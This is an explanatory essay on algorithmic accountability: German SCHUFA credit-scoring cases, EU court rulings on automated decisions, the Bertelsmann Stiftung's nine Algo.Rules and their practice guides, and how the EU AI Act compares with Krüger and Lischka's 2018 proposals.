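Companies may object that disclosure gives away trade secrets, for which Krüger and Lischka would rely on confidential inspections. They also quote the American lawyers Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who argued that lenders would keep improving their scores without secrecy because they want to avoid defaults. Their argument is plausible for a bank but less so for a credit agency, which sells its scores and could lose customers to anyone who copied them.

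Confidential inspection also makes it harder for people to manipulate the system. In New York, the matching method helps too, because a family that ranks a popular school first doesn't reduce its chances at its second choice. But Krüger and Lischka have no general answer to the conflict between preventing manipulation and giving counterfactual explanations, which are meant to tell people how to get a different result.

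Audits are expensive, so the authors would concentrate them on complex systems and those that could do serious harm. They don't estimate the cost, though their own example of the Heartbleed bug suggests that it matters. OpenSSL, a program that encrypts internet traffic, had essentially one full-time employee maintaining it, and a serious flaw went unnoticed for years even though anyone could read the code.

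People may be unable to use the explanations they get, and Dreyer and Schulz warned that more information doesn't automatically protect anyone's rights. Krüger and Lischka recommended help from consumer organizations and simulators that let people change the inputs and see how a score changes. They conceded that nobody knew how much the public understood about such systems, so their recommendations are more a plan for research than a solution.

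Lorena Jaume-Palasí, one of the experts who commented on the paper, thought that the existing authorities for finance, medicines and vehicles were much better placed to judge software in their fields than a general agency. Krüger and Lischka would split the work, with a central agency handling common standards and monitoring and the sector authorities providing expert judgment. This seems sensible, but they don't say whose decision would stand in a dispute. They also note that companies attract experts by offering better pay and careers, but don't explain how the state could compete.

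### Credit scoring in the courts

German credit scoring shows how much of this a determined individual can achieve. SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency, rates how likely people are to pay their debts, and banks, phone companies and landlords use its scores. In January 2014, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that SCHUFA had to tell a woman which personal data had gone into her score, but could keep the weights and comparison groups secret. She had initially failed to get financing for a car because of incorrect information from the agency. The ruling allowed her to find and correct false entries, but without knowing the weights she could hardly argue that an accurate entry counted for too much.

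The next case concerned a woman whose loan application a bank had rejected. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. If so, SCHUFA didn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Dreyer and Schulz had seen much the same limit in 2018. They thought Article 22 didn't apply when someone other than the system's user processed the data. The EU Court of Justice closed this gap on December 7, 2023, by ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The ruling partly met Krüger and Lischka's demand for rights against software that only advises, but a lender can still argue that the score was just one factor.

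In February 2025, the same court decided a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated assessment had led a phone company to refuse a customer a contract for about 10 euros a month. The court held that the agency owed her an intelligible explanation of how it had used her data. Giving her a complex formula would not suffice, but telling her how different data would have changed the result could be enough. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to the authority or court, which would weigh both sides' interests. The ruling comes close to the counterfactual explanations and qualified transparency of the 2018 paper, though both ideas were widespread by then. It is hard to reconcile with the blanket secrecy that SCHUFA won for its formula in 2014.

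German legislation has moved more slowly. In 2023 the EU court seriously doubted that Germany's scoring rule, Section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, was compatible with the GDPR. A government bill of February 2024 would have replaced the rule and banned addresses, social media data and bank transactions from scores, but it lapsed with the early election of 2025. In 2026, loan applicants' rights to an explanation and a review therefore come mainly from EU law. Since November 20, 2026, member states have had to apply a new Consumer Credit Directive, which lets borrowers demand an explanation and a human review whenever a credit check involves automated processing. This right is broader than Article 22, though it doesn't help tenants. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that a company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even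 if a human could have made it.

These rights apply to one person's score at a time. To look for patterns across scores, AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation asked people in 2018 to donate their SCHUFA records, and journalists from *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analyzed more than 2,000 of them. They found people whom SCHUFA rated as risky although it held no negative information about them. Because the donors were volunteers, the journalists couldn't say how common this was in the population.

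## The Algo.Rules, later law and Lischka's work after 2018

A court case about a credit score usually comes years after the score was designed, so the Ethics of Algorithms project also wanted to reach the people who build, buy and run such software before it harms anyone. Lischka and Stöcker had already suggested professional ethics for developers, and by mid-2018 the project was working on quality criteria, which became the Algo.Rules.

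### How the rules came about

The project first reviewed existing codes. In *Quality Criteria for Algorithmic Processes*, Rohde (2018) compared three of them. The first came from FAT/ML, a conference on fairness in machine learning, and the second from the policy council of the ACM, an American association of computer scientists. The third was the Asilomar AI Principles of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. Rohde examined each code's origins, demands and plans for implementation to find out what would suit German-speaking countries.

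The project also had older professional codes analyzed, such as the Hippocratic Oath and the Press Code. Carla Hustedt, Lischka's successor, presented the rules in the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Algo.Rules* (2019) and reported the finding that such codes are more likely to succeed if many different people help to develop them. The foundation therefore worked with iRights.Lab, a think tank on digital policy, to hold expert workshops, consult people by phone and run a public online survey. About 400 people took part, though that number doesn't measure their influence on the text.

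The rules came out in March 2019. Both the German text and the Bertelsmann Stiftung's publication record carry the date March 7, 2019. The foundation's 2020 guide for public administration gives 2018, but the online survey only opened on November 25 of that year. Another of the foundation's pages gives April 2019.

Lischka led the project until he left in July 2018, the month Rohde's comparison appeared. Hustedt led it during the online survey and when the rules were published. The preparatory work began under Lischka, but the rules list no individual authors, so we cannot say that he wrote them.

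### What the nine rules require

The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Algo.Rules* cover systems that significantly affect people's lives or society, whether the software learns from data or follows rules that a programmer wrote. They address programmers and the people who collect data, set goals, design how results appear on a screen or use those results at work.

| Rule | What developers and operators have to do |
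|---|---|
| 1. Strengthen competency | Understand how the system works and what effects it could have; train new staff and exchange knowledge across disciplines |
| 2. Define responsibilities | Make a person or organization answerable for the effects, and never shift this to the software, its users or the people affected |
| 3. Document goals and anticipated impact | Before use, record the goals, the values behind them, the data and the models, and assess the impact, including discrimination; repeat this regularly for systems that learn |
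| 4. Guarantee security | Test the system in a protected environment before use, and protect it and its data against attacks and manipulation |
| 5. Provide labeling | Let people know that a decision or prediction comes from an algorithm, especially if the system imitates a human |
| 6. Ensure intelligibility | Publish information on the data, models and possible effects in plain language; check whether a simpler system would do about as well |
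| 7. Safeguard manageability | Keep the whole system under human control and open to change; otherwise don't use it |
| 8. Monitor impact | Check regularly that the system meets its goals and complies with the law, allow independent audits, and correct the causes of any harm |
| 9. Establish complaint mechanisms | Give affected people a detailed explanation on request and an easy, effective way to complain; record complaints and the response |

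Some of the rules are quite demanding. If nobody can oversee or change a system, the seventh rule would require an organization to give it up, even if it works well. The eighth would let a company like Northpointe protect its trade secrets, but not from an independent auditor. The ninth goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR because it also applies when a human makes the final decision and lets organizations request information on behalf of the people affected. But it sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't explicitly require the operator to change a wrong decision.

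Hustedt wrote that the rules contain no moral norms. They are formal criteria, meant as a basis for ethical debate and for enforcing existing law, and she thought this made them usable in many cultures. This is an advantage if people disagree about values, but it also makes the rules narrower than Lischka's earlier work with Krüger, which made demands on an algorithm's goal. Under the Algo.Rules, an insurer could charge unlucky people more as long as it documented that goal, weighed the consequences, labeled the score and answered every complaint. The insurer would have to consider the common good, but nobody else would have to agree with the result.

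### From rules to practice

The Bertelsmann Stiftung then wrote guides for the people who were supposed to apply the rules. The first, *Praxisleitfaden zu den Algo.Rules* (2020), was for developers and their managers. It cites a survey by the British think tank Doteveryone, in which about 60 percent of AI developers were unsure whether their products might harm people or society, and 78 percent wanted practical help in thinking about this.

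Developers first estimate how serious the harm could be, how many people it could affect and how likely it is. They then assess how dependent people are on the system by asking whether a human checks the result, whether people can avoid the system without suffering for it, and whether anyone can reverse the decision. The answers determine how thoroughly they should apply each rule. An automatic cooling system needs much less attention than hospital software that diagnoses diseases.

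The guide consists mostly of questions and deliberately prescribes no exact procedure. It advises teams to start with whichever rule is likely to bring "quick wins". That is sensible for a busy team, but the foundation wants people to treat the nine rules as a unit, and a company could easily stop after the convenient ones.

A guide for public administration, the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Handreichung für die digitale Verwaltung*, followed in December 2020. It divides a project into planning, development and use, and assigns the work to eleven roles, from the head of an agency to the employee who uses the software. It draws on three real systems: Austrian software that estimates job seekers' chances on the labor market, crime forecasts for the police in North Rhine-Westphalia, and Bobbi, a chatbot that answers questions about Berlin's public services. Officials who cannot program can still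 influence such systems, for instance by including requirements in the call for tenders.

By then, critics were asking whether such guidelines had any effect. Veronika Thiel collected 109 of them from 95 organizations for AlgorithmWatch between May and October 2019. Many came from organizations with no power to bind anyone, so Thiel's *Viel Lärm um Wenig* (2020) concentrated on 32 guidelines, such as company pledges, that should have had some means of enforcement. Only three clearly had one. Four more mentioned some form of supervision without making clear what authority the supervisors had. Together, these seven made up 6 percent of the 109 guidelines.

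Thiel's explanation was that profit still came well before ethics. Apple belonged to the Partnership on AI, whose members promise to work toward protecting privacy, while Apple employees listened to recordings of people talking to its assistant Siri. According to Thiel, the company stopped only when it faced a class action. She wanted an ethics seal and could imagine regulation like that for medical devices. Thiel doesn't name the Algo.Rules, but her criticism applies to them too, because companies face no penalty for ignoring them.

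The foundation didn't really dispute this. In March 2019, less than two weeks after the rules came out, it had invited people in Brussels to discuss how to make ethical guidelines more binding. In *From principles to practice*, the Bertelsmann Stiftung conceded that, like many others, it was struggling to get its principles applied. Unlike Thiel, it attributed this to words like "transparency" meaning different things to different people, which left developers unsure what to do and supervisors unsure what to check.

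Its answer was a 2020 working paper with VDE, a German standards organization, and researchers from several universities. They proposed a label like the EU's energy label for household appliances, with separate ratings for transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. To rate a system, they break each value down into criteria, each criterion into indicators, and each indicator into something an inspector can observe. For transparency, a criterion might be that affected people know about the system. An indicator would be whether the operator informs them, and the observable would be the notice they receive.

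The same paper sorts uses of AI into five classes according to the possible harm and how much people depend on the decision. The lowest class needs no regulation, and in the highest nobody should use AI at all. This method could help both authorities and companies. But nobody had tested the label in practice when the foundation presented it. A voluntary label also has much the same weakness as a voluntary code, because the companies with the worst products have the least reason to use it.

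### The 2018 proposals and the AI Act

Little public record exists of Lischka's views on AI regulation since he left the foundation. Ghost's *Konrad Lischka* lists a blog under his name whose three latest posts, from December 2024 to June 2025, have titles about subjects such as white roof tiles, robot density and Canada. We can therefore compare the law only with what he and Krüger proposed in 2018.

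The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It bans a few practices, such as predicting from profiling or personality traits alone that someone will commit a crime. It classifies other uses as high-risk, including software for school admissions, hiring, credit scoring, welfare benefits, policing and the courts. Chatbots and deepfakes mainly need labels, and most other systems face few duties.

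| Proposal of 2018 | What the AI Act provides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Classify systems by risk | Banned, high-risk and less regulated uses | Adopted |
| Tell people that a system is assessing them | Operators must do so for the listed high-risk uses, even if the software only advises | Adopted for high-risk uses |
| Assess the impact before use | A duty for public bodies, private providers of public services, lenders, and life and health insurers | Partly adopted |
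| Publish the results | A public EU register of high-risk systems, to which public bodies add a summary of their assessment; police and migration entries stay closed | Partly adopted |
| Explain decisions | A right to learn what part the system played and the main reasons for a decision with serious effects | Adopted for high-risk uses |
| Let people object and get a human review | A complaint to the supervisory authority, but no new right to have the decision reviewed | Partly adopted |
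| Create a public agency for algorithmic systems | National supervisors, with no general approval of systems before sale | Partly adopted |
| Let the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency sue | Nothing, though consumer associations can bring group actions over breaches of the Act | Absent |
| Promote a variety of systems | No such duty on the state or on operators | Absent |

The similarities don't show that the project influenced the Act, since most of these ideas came from other people and several were already part of an international debate.

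The Act's definition of AI leaves out some of the software that worried Lischka most. It covers systems that infer how to produce a result from the data they receive, but not programs that only follow rules written by people. New York's matching program follows a fixed procedure, and so did the French system that allocated university places. A European city that used such a program could probably avoid the Act's duties, even though school admissions are on the high-risk list. The Algo.Rules would cover it, because they apply to both kinds of software.

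The Act's duty to assess effects on fundamental rights also doesn't cover private companies that use AI to sort job applications, although hiring is a high-risk use. These companies do have to tell applicants about the system. Kyle Behm would have known that software was judging him, but none of the seven employers would have had to consider in advance how their tests affect people with a history of mental illness. The high-risk classification doesn't depend on how many employers use the same test, whereas the matrix in the VDE paper takes into account whether people have any alternative.

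The Act requires weaker independent checks than Krüger and Lischka wanted. For most of the listed high-risk uses, developers check their own systems for compliance. Supervisors can demand documents and, if necessary, the source code, which resembles the confidential inspection proposed in 2018. But the Act gives independent researchers no general right to test these systems.

The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, has applied in full since February 2024. It lets approved researchers request internal data from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to study risks to society. These services must also offer at least one way of ranking content that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Lischka and Stöcker had asked for research access and a choice of ranking methods, and the law partly meets both demands.

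### Delays and supervision

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on December 2, 2027, for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. On that timetable, the parts of the Act closest to the 2018 proposals help almost nobody in late 2026. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025.

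In February 2026, the German cabinet approved a bill making the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecommunications, energy, post and railways, the main supervisor of AI. Under the bill, the financial regulator BaFin supervises AI in finance, and the authorities that already inspect products such as machinery keep their role. This division resembles the one Krüger and Lischka had suggested. The Bundesnetzagentur has also run an advice desk since July 2025, but it is for companies and does little for people with complaints.

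### General-purpose models

The 2017 and 2018 papers do not discuss general-purpose models, which can write a letter, a computer program and an assessment of a job applicant. Krüger and Lischka's method starts from a system's goal, and a general-purpose model has no single goal in that sense. Its developer doesn't know everything people will use it for, while an employer who uses it to assess applicants knows the purpose but very little about the model.

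The AI Act divides the duties between them. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a tool for a high-risk use, such as hiring, takes on the duties of a high-risk system's developer once those duties apply.
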